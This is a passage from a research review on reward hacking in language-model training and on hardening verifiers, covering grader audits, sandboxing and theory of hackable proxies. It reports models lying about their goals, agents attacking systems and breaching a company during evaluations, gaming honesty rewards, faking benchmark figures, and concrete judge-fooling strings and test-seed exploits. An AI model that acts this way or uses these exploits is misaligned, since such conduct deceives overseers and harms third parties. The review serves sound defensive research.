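The proposed explanation is that permission changes what else the model learns when it learns to hack. If the prompt forbids an exploit but the verifier rewards it, each successful hack also rewards disobedience, and training can reinforce disobedience in general. If the prompt allows the exploit, the model is following instructions when it uses it, so there is less reason for the behaviour to generalise to lying or sabotage.

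This does not necessarily conflict with the CheatBench result that warnings usually reduced cheating, because CheatBench warned finished models and did not train them on the outcome. In training, a warning may also reduce hacking at first, but any hack that occurs despite it still earns the reward.

Inoculation does not repair the verifier, so the policy still learns to pass it without doing the task. Developers who need the policy to do the task also have to fix the verifier.

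### Misconduct aimed at a grader

Anthropic's August 2026 study points to a narrower spread. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model in environments they had deliberately made vulnerable. According to Phan and colleagues, the trained agents attacked third-party systems in simulated evaluations to get higher rewards. But the misbehaviour appeared mainly when a grader was visible. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report, says the study shows that cheating generalises to more serious misalignment, but omits this condition.

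The two studies suggest different patterns of misconduct. The model in the 2025 study lied about its goals when someone asked about them, even though it had no score to gain. The 2026 agents behaved more like systems that pursue reward wherever they can see how to get it. Such an agent could behave harmlessly in an ordinary conversation but attack a computer system during an evaluation. Testing it only without a grader would therefore understate the risk, and testing it only with one would overstate how much it misbehaves elsewhere.

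The later study does not refute the earlier one, because the training environments differed and a visible grader may bring out only some of what a model has learned. The later study also used deliberately vulnerable environments, so it shows what training can produce but not how often normal training produces it. Both studies come from the same company and share some researchers, so a replication at another organization would add more than comparing the two again.

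Events outside these experiments suggest that agents sometimes act with a grader in mind. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic reversed a training run after agents began addressing reviewers their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to collect a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how their scorer worked.

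Models can cheat even without a visible grader. CheatBench's mathematics tasks have no checker for the agent to satisfy, yet every model opened the planted proofs in more than half of its runs. However, the prompts told the agents that they were being tested, and expecting to be assessed may have had the same effect as seeing a grader.

Cheating can also spread to more harmful forms of cheating without becoming general misconduct. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that models trained on examples of nearly harmless hacks later used hacks that required causing serious harm and evading oversight. According to the post, this is only some evidence of a wider problem, partly because the models may have recognised that they were being tested. The contrast between GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 in EleutherAI's experiments suggests that a result from one model family may not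 apply to another.

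## Making a verifier harder to game

Inoculation prompting does not fix a verifier's faults. The best time to fix them is before training, when no policy has yet learned to exploit them.

### Fuzzing before training

Ray, whose search found exploits within a few queries, also describes a systematic way to look for them. A developer writes tasks with known answers and generates many responses by altering the answers in chosen ways. The developer then runs every response through a permissive and a strict version of the verifier and inspects those that only the permissive version accepts.

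Suppose the question is 7 × 8 and the response is "56 seems likely, but the final answer is 54". A checker that takes the first number as the answer accepts this response, while one that requires a marked final answer rejects it. The developer can find the faulty rule by looking at why the two checkers disagree.

Ray tried the method on arithmetic, short Python functions and tool calls, which are structured requests that a model writes to operate other software, such as a calendar. The permissive verifiers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. Ray also added the strict checks one at a time:

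| Task | Check added | Wrong responses still accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None (the first number counts) | 83% |
| | Final answer must be marked | 23% |
| | No contradictory final answers | 23% |
| | Tight numerical tolerance | 0% |
| Tool calls | None (required fields must be present) | 87% |
| | Correct tool | 75% |
| | Correct values | 37% |
| | No extra fields | 25% |
| | No duplicate fields | 12% |
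| | No text around the request | 0% |
| Code | None (printed output counts) | 55% |
| | Correct returned values | 26% |
| | Hidden tests | 0% |

These figures depend on the order of the checks. The check for contradictory answers removed no responses, perhaps because the marking rule had already removed the contradictory ones.

The zeros show only that the strict versions lacked the bugs that Ray had planted. The comparison misses any fault that both versions share, because both then give the same result. The tool-call and programming sets also contained no correct responses, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. In a separate test on 20 programs, four of them correct, the strict verifier made no mistakes and the permissive one accepted all 20.

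Ray then tested existing open-source checkers. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. Both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses, so the SymPy checker's lower overall acceptance rate, 40% against 50%, comes entirely from rejecting wrong responses that Math-Verify accepted, though Ray treats it as a drawback of strictness. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it could not parse any of them, so its perfect score doesn't show whether it would reject a well-formed tool call with the wrong contents.

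### Keeping the candidate away from the grader

The next step is to limit what the candidate can read or change. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the effect of four such defences on 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The multi-step tasks included searching logs, cleaning data and speeding up programs. In the ordinary version of the tasks, the agent's workspace contained grading scripts and related files, as it does in many public benchmarks.

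One task required an agent to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 instead copied them from a metadata file that already listed them. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task as intended.

| Defence | What it does | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% |
| Random intermediate outputs | Changes file names or codes for each run | 5.2% |
| Step verification | Recomputes intermediate results | 4.4% |
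| Reduced file access | Shows the agent only the files it needs | 4.1% |
| Protected grading | Runs the grader outside the agent's environment and rejects malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | | 0.8% |

Task success was 83.2% without the defences and 82.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If each defence removed its share of exploits independently of the others, the four together would leave about 1.3%. The measured 0.8% suggests that the defences mostly block different exploits.

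Thaman identified exploits with fixed rules, which may miss new kinds of exploits. Exploit rates rose for every model on harder versions of the tasks, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence that the rate will be low on harder ones.

A harness should also measure results itself instead of trusting the candidate's report. In another of Thaman's tasks, the submission checker looked only for three performance figures and a file meant to contain a trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker, invented plausible figures and submitted an empty file. The submission passed, but a separate grader exposed the fake by recomputing the results on hidden data. Froger and colleagues' Gaia2 verifier also checks an agent's changes directly, including their order and timing.

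Hidden tests work only if the candidate cannot reconstruct them. Rajan found a program for decoding data stored in DNA that passed by regenerating the hidden text, because the grader always used the same random seed. A patch in one training set checked for the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. A harness can avoid this by choosing a new seed after the candidate submits its work, and recording that seed so others can reproduce the verdict.

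### Attacking and repairing the verifier

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated both separating the verifier from the agent's environment and searching for remaining faults. Their software runs a known solution to see which files the solution changes. It then copies only those files or folders from the agent's environment to a separate one, where the verifier runs.

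One model reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task, and a second model patches any flaw the first one exploits. Each patch must pass three checks. A reviewer rejects it if it weakens the test or changes the task, known honest solutions must still pass, and a model that has not seen the verifier must still be able to solve the task. The first model then attacks the patched verifier.

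The team used GPT-5.6-Luna to attack and repair 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, then tested the results with stronger models. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded. Another model judged whether each pass was a hack.

| Attempt | Original | After separation | After separation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
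| Attack with descriptions of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separating the grader from the agent's environment blocks tampering but does not make a narrow test cover more, so it barely hindered an attacker that could read the code. In one task, which involved fixing a fault in the astronomy library Astropy, the harness graded the agent's work in a new environment but copied in the whole project folder, including tests that the agent could have replaced. The repair loop changed the harness to copy only the file that needed fixing.

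Like an attacker without hints, a policy in training usually cannot read the verifier's code. But the policy can learn what passes from thousands of verdicts, so an attack limited to a few attempts is an imperfect comparison.

Repeating the attacks after each patch helped. When the team instead collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and made a single repair, with the same safeguards for honest solutions, Opus 5 still succeeded in 24.5% of attacks without hints and 83.3% with the code. Some tasks have several independent faults. One task accepted fake software packages, fake running processes and fake program files, so fixing one fault left the others exploitable.

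### Measuring errors on the policy's own outputs

Before training, developers test the verifier on responses that they or an attacking model wrote. Once training starts, they can sample the policy's outputs and check them more thoroughly than the verifier does.

Rajan did this for a set of successful runs that another team had used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. For each task, a model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the results of the accepted patch with those of the reference fix. Of the 873 patches whose code differed from the reference fix, 169 (19.4%) also behaved differently on an input described in the task.

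Many of those differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A model reviewer judged 60 of the patches (6.9%) to be wrong, including one that removed security checks from a login service. With two model reviewers, the rate is 6.4% if both must call a patch wrong and 10.5% if only one must. No person labelled the cases.

Measuring a verifier's error rate once is not enough, because the rate can change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a weak model judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

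A trusted check can also supply some of the rewards, but in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the worst fault required a trusted check on every other step.

### Retraining a model judge

If the verifier is a language model, a developer can search for text that fools it and train it to reject that text. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) describes such a search. For each of 50 questions, a program prompts the verifier to write the final step of a solution and collects its most probable continuations, up to seven tokens long. The program then submits each continuation as a complete answer and keeps those that the verifier wrongly accepts. These strings are probable outputs for a language model, so a policy might also produce them in training.

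The search found large sets of strings for six general-purpose judges. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90% of the problems had at least one string in the set that fooled the judge. That is a worst case, because a policy would have to produce the right string for each problem. But "Okay," alone fooled Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the dataset. When the team instead added the strings to full but wrong solutions, the Qwen and Gemma judges accepted at most 23% of them.

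Filtering out suspicious text helped some judges far more than others. Removing strings with special symbols, role markers or words such as "answer" cut Omni-Judge's false-positive rate from 30.4% to 1.4%. For another judge, Qwen3-30B, the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also caused false positives.

The team therefore fine-tuned the judges on 10,000 examples each. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, which the judge had to accept, and half were trigger strings or realistic wrong answers, which it had to reject. They then trained policies against the original and retrained versions of the Qwen3-30B judge, with ten runs on each of two mathematics datasets. False positives led to collapse in eight of the 20 runs with the original judge and in none with the retrained judge.

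Gupta and Joshi report that retraining lowered the mean number of false positives from 655 to 42 and the median from 168 to 40. The mean fell by a factor of about sixteen because a few collapsed runs had produced very many false positives, while a typical run improved by a factor of about four.

A new search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. Training on a wider variety of triggers may help. When Li, Wu and Liu balanced the training examples across nine types of trigger, Omni-Judge accepted 10.0% of strings found on other families of models, compared with 32.3% when they sampled the same pool without regard to type. Balancing made no difference for Qwen3-30B.

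### The price of strictness

A verifier that rejects every response has no false positives, so a lower false-positive rate means little without the false-negative rate. Suppose a loose verifier accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones, while a strict one accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 40% of correct ones. The gap in average advantage between correct and wrong responses is J/σ, where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, as in the theory of random errors.

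| Measure | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's index, J | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Passes that are fake, when 20% of responses are correct | 47% | 25% |
| Gap in advantage, when 20% are correct | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Passes that are fake, when 50% are correct | 18% | 8% |
| Gap in advantage, when 50% are correct | 1.41 | 1.17 |

The strict verifier gives cleaner passes on both tasks, but it slows learning on the easier one without weakening the training signal on the harder one. Gupta and Joshi note that published advice conflicts, with one study recommending fewer fake passes and another a higher J. If the policy can learn to trigger fake passes, neither measure reflects that risk, and the strict verifier becomes more attractive.

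Correct responses can make up a large share of what a strict checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected mathematics responses, of which 38.5% were correct. One remedy is to have a small model recheck only the rejected responses. This raised average scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. However, the small model may accept some incorrect responses, and the study did not report how many.

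Automatic repairs have the same problem. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment with a single repair, removing the safeguards cut successful attacks with the verifier's code from 83.3% to 72.5%. But honest solves also fell, from 93.1% on the original tasks to 83.0%. Some of the apparent security gain may have come from making the tasks harder to pass by any means.

Rajan's 61.9% figure for defective repair tests comes from 105 tests that ran properly on the reference fix, of which 65 failed. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required a function to do the opposite of what its documentation described. Discarding these tests is necessary but not enough, because others passed on both the reference fix and the fake, so they blocked nothing. The $3.60 repair loop had this problem. A useful repair test must pass on the reference fix and fail on the fake. Rajan later obtained such tests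 for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

Even a test that meets both conditions can reject a valid solution that differs from the reference. Zeng and colleagues reduce this risk by trying the test on several honest solutions. Sometimes deciding how strict a test should be also requires scientific judgment. One grader that Rajan examined accepted a map of a physical property even though every value had been multiplied by 1.34. Rajan did not repair the grader because an expert would have to decide how much error a legitimate method may produce.

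### How patching can hide exploits

Suppose a verifier has 100 exploits and the developer's audit can detect 80 of them. Patching those 80 makes the verifier safer, but any exploit the policy still learns in further training will be one of the 20 that the audit can't detect. The developer would see a clean audit and a rising reward whether the policy was exploiting the verifier or getting better at the task.

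The patches remove the easier alternatives to the hidden exploits, though they do not create those exploits. Repeating the cycle with the same audit strengthens this effect. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes the underlying limit. An earlier version of its automated repair loop cut a stronger model's attack success on 77 Terminal Bench tasks from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the loop could patch only the exploits that its own attacker discovered. Thaman similarly expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

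There is little direct evidence that patching selects for hidden exploits, but a study of model judges cited by Gupta and Joshi suggests that it does. Policies trained against judges that did not reason before answering learned to fool those judges. When the researchers used reasoning judges instead, the policies' outputs also fooled the stronger judge that was supposed to measure true quality, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. With the better training judge, the usual measurement could no longer detect the hacking.

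Developers can make a verifier harder to game by fixing the cause of an exploit instead of blocking one example. If a judge accepts "Thought process:" as an answer, banning that phrase still lets "Solution" through, while requiring a final answer blocks both. It also helps to reserve one audit whose findings are not used to write patches. Once developers patch against that audit, a clean result from it is much weaker evidence, and they need a new one.

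### What to report about a verifier

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol because studies rarely describe a verifier well enough for others to reproduce its errors. The table combines their main recommendations with measures that Rajan, Ray, and Zeng and colleagues use.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The verifier's version and settings, and the share of responses it can parse | Different settings of one library can give different verdicts, and a checker may reject responses only because it cannot read them |
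| False positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training | Error rates change as the policy learns |
| Whether errors look random or follow a pattern the policy could learn | Patterned errors can cause collapse even when they are rare at first |
| Success rates for attacks, with the attacker's name, what it could see and how often the developer repeated the test | A stronger or better-informed attacker finds more exploits |
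| Honest success before and after each repair | A repair may block exploits by rejecting good work |
| The score from a trusted check beside the training reward | The reward alone cannot reveal hacking |
| Results from several training runs and more than one family of models | Some runs and models collapse when others do not |
| The verdicts, the code and an audit of the answer key | Others can then look for errors that the developer missed |

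Reports should also give the counts behind each rate, and treat a check that crashed or did not run as a failure. Counts are especially important when an attacker finds nothing. Rajan's agent failed to fake any of the 61 Terminal-Bench-Science tasks it completed. If those tasks were a random sample from a larger set, the same agent might still be able to fake nearly 5% of that set, at the 95% confidence level.

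## Which fitness functions are safe to select on

A verifier that passes every audit may still have exploits, and selection over thousands of candidates can find them. A developer who uses its score as a fitness function therefore needs to know whether a worse system can ever score higher. For a single policy in training, a 2022 theorem implies that this is almost always possible. In Kenneth Harris's 2026 model of populations of AI systems that design their own successors, selection drives fitness to its maximum under certain conditions, but a system may reach high fitness either by being useful or by exploiting the measure.

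### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Their cleaning robot's reward is the total value of the rooms it cleans, so whether a proxy is unhackable depends on the values it assigns to the rooms. The table lists the values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order, starting with the attic-only proxy from the earlier example.

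| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | One room never outscores two |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

The last two rows use the same proxy, which counts rooms. It is safe only if the kitchen is worth no more than the attic and bedroom combined, so a developer who doesn't know the true values cannot tell whether the proxy is safe.

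The true reward can also fall while an unhackable proxy stays the same. Under the proxy that ignores the kitchen, a robot that used to clean all three rooms can stop cleaning the kitchen and keep its score of 2, while the true reward falls from 3 to 2. The definition allows this because the proxy did not rise. Selection on this proxy would neither favour nor remove robots that skip the kitchen.

The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic and kitchen on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth. Its proxy reward averages 0.9 and its true reward averages 1.8. Another robot cleans only the attic every day, and both its rewards are 1. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy reward but cuts the true reward by almost half.

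### The theorem and its exceptions

Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is unhackable across all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions at random) only if it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A constant reward is useless for selection, and a proxy with exactly the right ranking is as hard to write as the true reward.

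The proof uses visit counts, which record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts, and moving a policy in that direction increases its value. Unless the proxy and the true reward point in exactly the same direction, some small change to the policy raises its value under one and lowers it under the other.

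Restricting training to good policies doesn't help. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, and for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Both sets leave room to adjust a policy slightly in every direction.

When the set of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy exists as long as the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated this theorem without the condition about visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected it. Skalse and colleagues' proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies that it used to rank differently are tied, which gives a coarser ranking that never contradicts the original. If the visit counts do all lie on one line, any proxy that isn't constant must rank the policies in the true order or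 its exact reverse, so it can't give a coarser ranking.

A developer choosing between 20 finished systems is choosing from a finite set, so the exception applies. But the proof builds the safe proxy from the true reward, which the developer usually cannot calculate. The proxy may also allow very few ties between policies. In an example with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that only one pair of the four deterministic policies could be tied without making all four equal.

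Neither the result for finite policy sets nor the theorem for stochastic policies exactly fits language model training. A model's probabilities can vary continuously, so its policies don't form a finite set. Even billions of parameters can represent only a thin slice of all possible policies, and the theorem doesn't cover every such slice. The argument about directions still applies to the parameters. If some small change to them would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, the proxy is hackable.

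### How much the strict definition matters

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, because it counts even conflicts that training would never encounter. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, but the dishwashing reward still counts as hackable because a policy exists that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty.

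The definition also covers cases that most people wouldn't call cheating. Suppose a wrong program is worth 0, an adequate one 1, and an excellent one 3, and the tests reject only the wrong ones. A system that writes adequate programs 60% of the time and wrong ones otherwise has a pass rate of 60% and an average true reward of 0.6. A system that writes excellent programs 50% of the time and wrong ones otherwise has a lower pass rate, 50%, but a higher average true reward, 1.5. The pass rate is therefore hackable, even though the tests never accept a wrong program.

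Later definitions ignore some of these conflicts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition from *Correlated Proxies*, which considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy earns 50 and the optimised one earns 55, the proxy does not count as hackable, even if a better proxy could have led to a policy that earns 80.

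*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* instead ignores small conflicts. It studies world models, which predict how an environment responds to an agent's actions and can serve as training simulators. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. As with rewards, any simulator that isn't equivalent to the real environment is exploitable over a large enough set of policies, apart from trivial cases. Restricting the policies to a finite set guarantees a useful exception for rewards, but not for simulators.

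The paper then asks when the simulator and the real environment can disagree by more than a tolerance ε in both directions. Let δ be the largest error in the probability that the simulator gives to any set of next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Such a disagreement is impossible if the planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter, is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

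With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To extend it to 101 steps at the same tolerance, the developer would need to cut the error to 0.01%. A fitness function based on short simulations can therefore be fairly safe even if the same simulator would be dangerous for long ones.

Developers who want to stop selecting at the right point have to keep measuring the true reward, because it can fall and then rise again as selection on the proxy gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point, but this cannot hold for every true reward. Suppose a model's outputs receive scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and only those that score 2 or 4 are correct. A single output is correct 9% of the time. The highest-scoring of 25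 outputs is correct 73% of the time, the highest-scoring of 250 only 30%, and the highest-scoring of 2,500 about 92%.

### Programs that design their successors

The results for a single policy compare policies that a training algorithm might reach. If AI systems design their own successors, the outcome also depends on which designs they produce. Harris represents the possible designs as a branching tree in which each program designs its successors and no branch leads back to an earlier program. In biology, by contrast, mutations are random and roughly reversible.

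Humans control the fitness function, which determines how many successors each program gets the resources to run. The programs control the design kernel, Q(m, n), which is the probability that a successor of program n will be program m. If f(n) is the fitness of program n and y(n, t) is the amount of it running in generation t, then

y(m, t + 1) = sum over all n of Q(m, n) × f(n) × y(n, t)

Humans can give a program more successors, but they cannot choose what those successors will be. A gate that accepts or rejects individual modifications would give humans some control over that choice.

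A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3, but the successors it designs and all their descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A has three descendants in the first generation and B has two, but in the tenth generation A still has three and B has 1,024.

Harris measures this long-term growth with the lineage exponent. If Z(n, s) is the total number of descendants that program n has after s generations, its lineage exponent is

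g(n) = the limit of Z(n, s)^(1/s) as s grows

The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because all of the descendant's own descendants also belong to the ancestor's lineage. A group of programs takes over the population if its exponent is higher than everything else's, and a lineage dies out if its exponent is lower than the original program's. Equal exponents do not determine which lineage wins.

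Harris illustrates this with a tree in which each program has two possible successors, one fitter and one less fit. The original program has a fitness of 1, and the changes in fitness halve every generation, so fitness can approach 2 but never reach it. If a program is less fit than its parent, neither it nor its descendants can approach 2. Those descendants may be numerous for a while, but their share of the population eventually falls to zero.

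### When selection raises fitness

Average fitness can fall in this model because selection can favour only the designs that programs produce, and the design kernel may produce steadily worse ones. For example, if every program designs successors 10% less fit than itself, average fitness falls by 10% each generation.

One safeguard is to require every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could meet this requirement by proposing itself as one of its successors. The long-run geometric mean of average fitness then cannot fall below η times f*, the highest fitness the programs can reach. With η at 20% and f* at 10, that floor is 2. But average fitness may still fluctuate forever, because the successors of a preserved program can be much worse.

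Harris's stronger condition, locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can produce only copies of itself. If reachable fitness also has an upper limit, f*, average fitness converges to f* and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to it.

Suppose that f* is 10 and η is 10%. At least some of the locked copies with fitness above 9.5 keep multiplying by more than 9.5 each generation. The rest of the population grows more slowly. Programs with fitness of 9.5 or less multiply by at most 9.5. An unlocked program with a fitness of 10 has ten successors, but on average at least one is a locked copy with a fitness of 10, so at most nine join the rest of the population. The locked copies above 9.5 therefore take over. The same argument works for any threshold between 9 and 10, so average fitness approaches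 10.

The fitness function needs an upper limit, because without one a new program can be so fit that its successors outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If most of those successors have zero fitness, so does a large share of the population, and the next exceptional program can repeat the process. With η at 10%, nearly 90% of the population can repeatedly fall to zero fitness, even while average fitness reaches ever higher peaks. A test score out of 100 has an upper limit, but a fitness function based on revenue may have no obvious one.

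Convergence also has a drawback, because the locked copies that take over the population no longer design anything new. The theorem does not give a time by which fitness will be close to its maximum, and that maximum depends on what the programs can design and tend to design. The model also tracks population shares, which can become arbitrarily small, whereas in a real population of 1,000 systems a promising design could disappear before it spread. The model assumes that each program's fitness is fixed, but if developers patch the verifier, the fitness of existing programs can change, and the dominant locked copies may no longer be the fittest.

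### From fitness to usefulness

High fitness is valuable only if it indicates that a program is useful. Harris treats a program's utility to people as uncertain, even to someone who knows its fitness and has read its code. The important quantity is μ(f), the expected utility of a program with fitness f. If locking holds, fitness has an upper limit, and μ is continuous and bounded, the population's expected utility converges to μ(f*).

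Continuity matters because fitness may approach its maximum without reaching it. Suppose a program is safe only if it passes every safety test, and the population evolves programs that pass 99% of the tests, then 99.9%, then 99.99%, and so on, without ever reaching 100%. If each of these programs has a dangerous fault, the population never becomes safe, and its expected utility does not approach that of a program with a perfect score.

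Boundedness matters because a rare program can do enormous harm. Harris gives the example of a utility equal to the logarithm of fitness, which is minus infinity for a program with zero fitness. One such program makes the population's average utility minus infinity, however small its share. Even a finite loss can dominate the average for a long time. If an ordinary program contributes 1 and a catastrophic one contributes −1,000,000, average utility is about −9 when one program in 100,000 is catastrophic. The theorem may still guarantee a good result in the limit, but the harm would occur before the population reached it.

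Even when all the conditions hold, μ(f*) may be low. Suppose that 60% of the programs with the highest possible fitness are honest and have a utility of 1 each, while the other 40% exploit the fitness function and have a utility of −2 each. Selecting for maximum fitness then gives an expected utility of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the average result is harmful.

The actual result may be better or worse than this average. Programs that descend from one ancestor can share its flaws, so the final population might consist almost entirely of honest programs or almost entirely of exploiting ones. Harris also assumes that the population's utility is the sum of its members' contributions, which leaves out harm that programs can do only by working together.

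### Selection for both capability and deception

Harris then considers a fitness function that rewards two traits. One is genuine capability, and the other is deception that makes a system look better to human evaluators. In his model, the two contributions add up:

f = f_C + f_D

A program can have any combination of the two traits, and its successors inherit changes to each trait independently. With locking and bounded fitness, selection then drives each trait's contribution to its maximum.

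Suppose capability can add at most 8 to a system's fitness and deception at most 2. Because every combination is possible, the maximum fitness is 10, and the earlier theorem shows that average fitness converges to it. If deception's average contribution stayed at 1.5, average fitness could never exceed 9.5. Average fitness can approach 10 only if both average contributions approach their maximums, so high capability can't make up for a lack of deception.

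The contributions do not have to be additive for this to happen. If fitness were the product of two positive contributions, it would also be highest only when both were at their maximum. The result fails if capability alone can reach the maximum score. On a test scored out of 100, for example, a fully capable honest system and a less capable deceptive one can both score 100, so selection favors neither. On a harder test where honest systems can reach only 70, deception would again raise the highest achievable score.

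Independence is a stronger assumption, and without it the outcome can be better or worse. Suppose each system has ten units of effort to divide between capability and deception, and each unit of capability adds 1 to fitness. If each unit of deception adds 2, the fittest system puts all ten units into deception and has no capability. If each unit of deception adds only 0.5, the fittest system puts all ten into capability and is honest. Developers can therefore reduce selection for deception by making it add less fitness than the same effort spent on capability, even if they cannot make deception impossible.

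Selecting for capability could also increase deception, even if deception added little to fitness, because more capable systems may be better at deceiving people.

Language models can quickly get better at persuading a judge. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), models competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. GPT-4o played the client and chose a winner from the bids without seeing the bidders' true abilities. After a session, each model reflected on the result and rewrote its strategy. When the instructions allowed deception, one Qwen model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims.

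The experiment does not fully support Ying and colleagues' conclusion that deception arises spontaneously and is evolutionarily stable, meaning that other strategies could not displace it. The Qwen model made at least one false claim in 94% of its sessions before it revised its strategy, so deception was already common. Each model also revised its strategy only once, which is not enough to show that any strategy is stable. GPT-4o was both the client and the auditor, although its judgements closely matched those of human annotators.

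### Exploits that deceive nobody

Harris suggests that developers could reduce selection for deceiving people by basing reproduction on automated, objective criteria. A system gains nothing by flattering an evaluator if a program runs its code and counts the correct outputs. But he concedes that selecting on an automated score can still lead to reward hacking and lower utility.

His proof applies to any exploit that adds to fitness under the same assumptions, because it uses only the size of f_D and not the fact that f_D comes from deception. The exploit could be a kernel that fools a timer, a patch that interferes with a test report, or an answer that a parser misreads. If it adds to the score and varies independently of capability, selection maximises it in the same way. Objective criteria therefore remove the reward for deceiving people, but not for hacking the check. Requiring a formal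 proof leaves less room for hacking, but a system can still exploit whatever the specification omits.

Objective criteria may not eliminate deception either. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained on hackable tests also began to lie about its goals, so the exploit and the deception were not independent in Harris's sense. Selecting for the exploit could then spread the deception, even if no person influenced fitness.

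### How fast an exploit spreads

A small advantage is enough for an exploit to take over. Suppose that 1% of a population uses an exploit that makes its fitness 10% higher, and that every program designs successors like itself. The ratio of exploiting to ordinary programs starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. After t generations it is

1.1^t / 99

This passes 1 when t exceeds ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48.2. Exploiting programs therefore make up more than half the population after 49 generations, and more than 90% after 72. With an advantage of only 1%, they would need 462 generations to pass half. An evolutionary search that scores a new generation every few minutes could run that many in days, whereas a company that releases a few models a year would need more than a century.

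The calculation depends on faithful copying. If an exploit gives a 10% advantage but one successor in ten loses it and becomes an ordinary program, the exploiting group multiplies by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. Ordinary programs multiply by at least 1, so the exploit slowly disappears unless programs rediscover it. To spread, it has to pass to more than about 91% of successors. Locked copies always pass it on, so the locking that makes selection reliable also preserves exploits.

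This supports a criticism of an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that competition between AI systems will tend to produce selfish and deceptive ones. The essay *the selfish machine* accepts that the market selects among AI systems but objects that natural selection comes in many forms, which differ, for example, in how faithfully traits are copied and how sharply fitness changes after a small modification. Whether selection favours an exploit depends on such details, and developers can influence some of them.

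Random audits can have the same effect as unfaithful copying. If an audit catches one in ten exploiting programs each generation, and developers allow those programs no successors, the exploiting group again multiplies by 0.99. An audit that misses most exploiting programs can therefore still stop an exploit with a small advantage, provided it rarely penalises honest programs. But if the exploit doubles fitness, the audit has to catch more than half of the programs using it. As with patching, selection would favour exploits that the audit cannot detect.

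### Improving the test during selection

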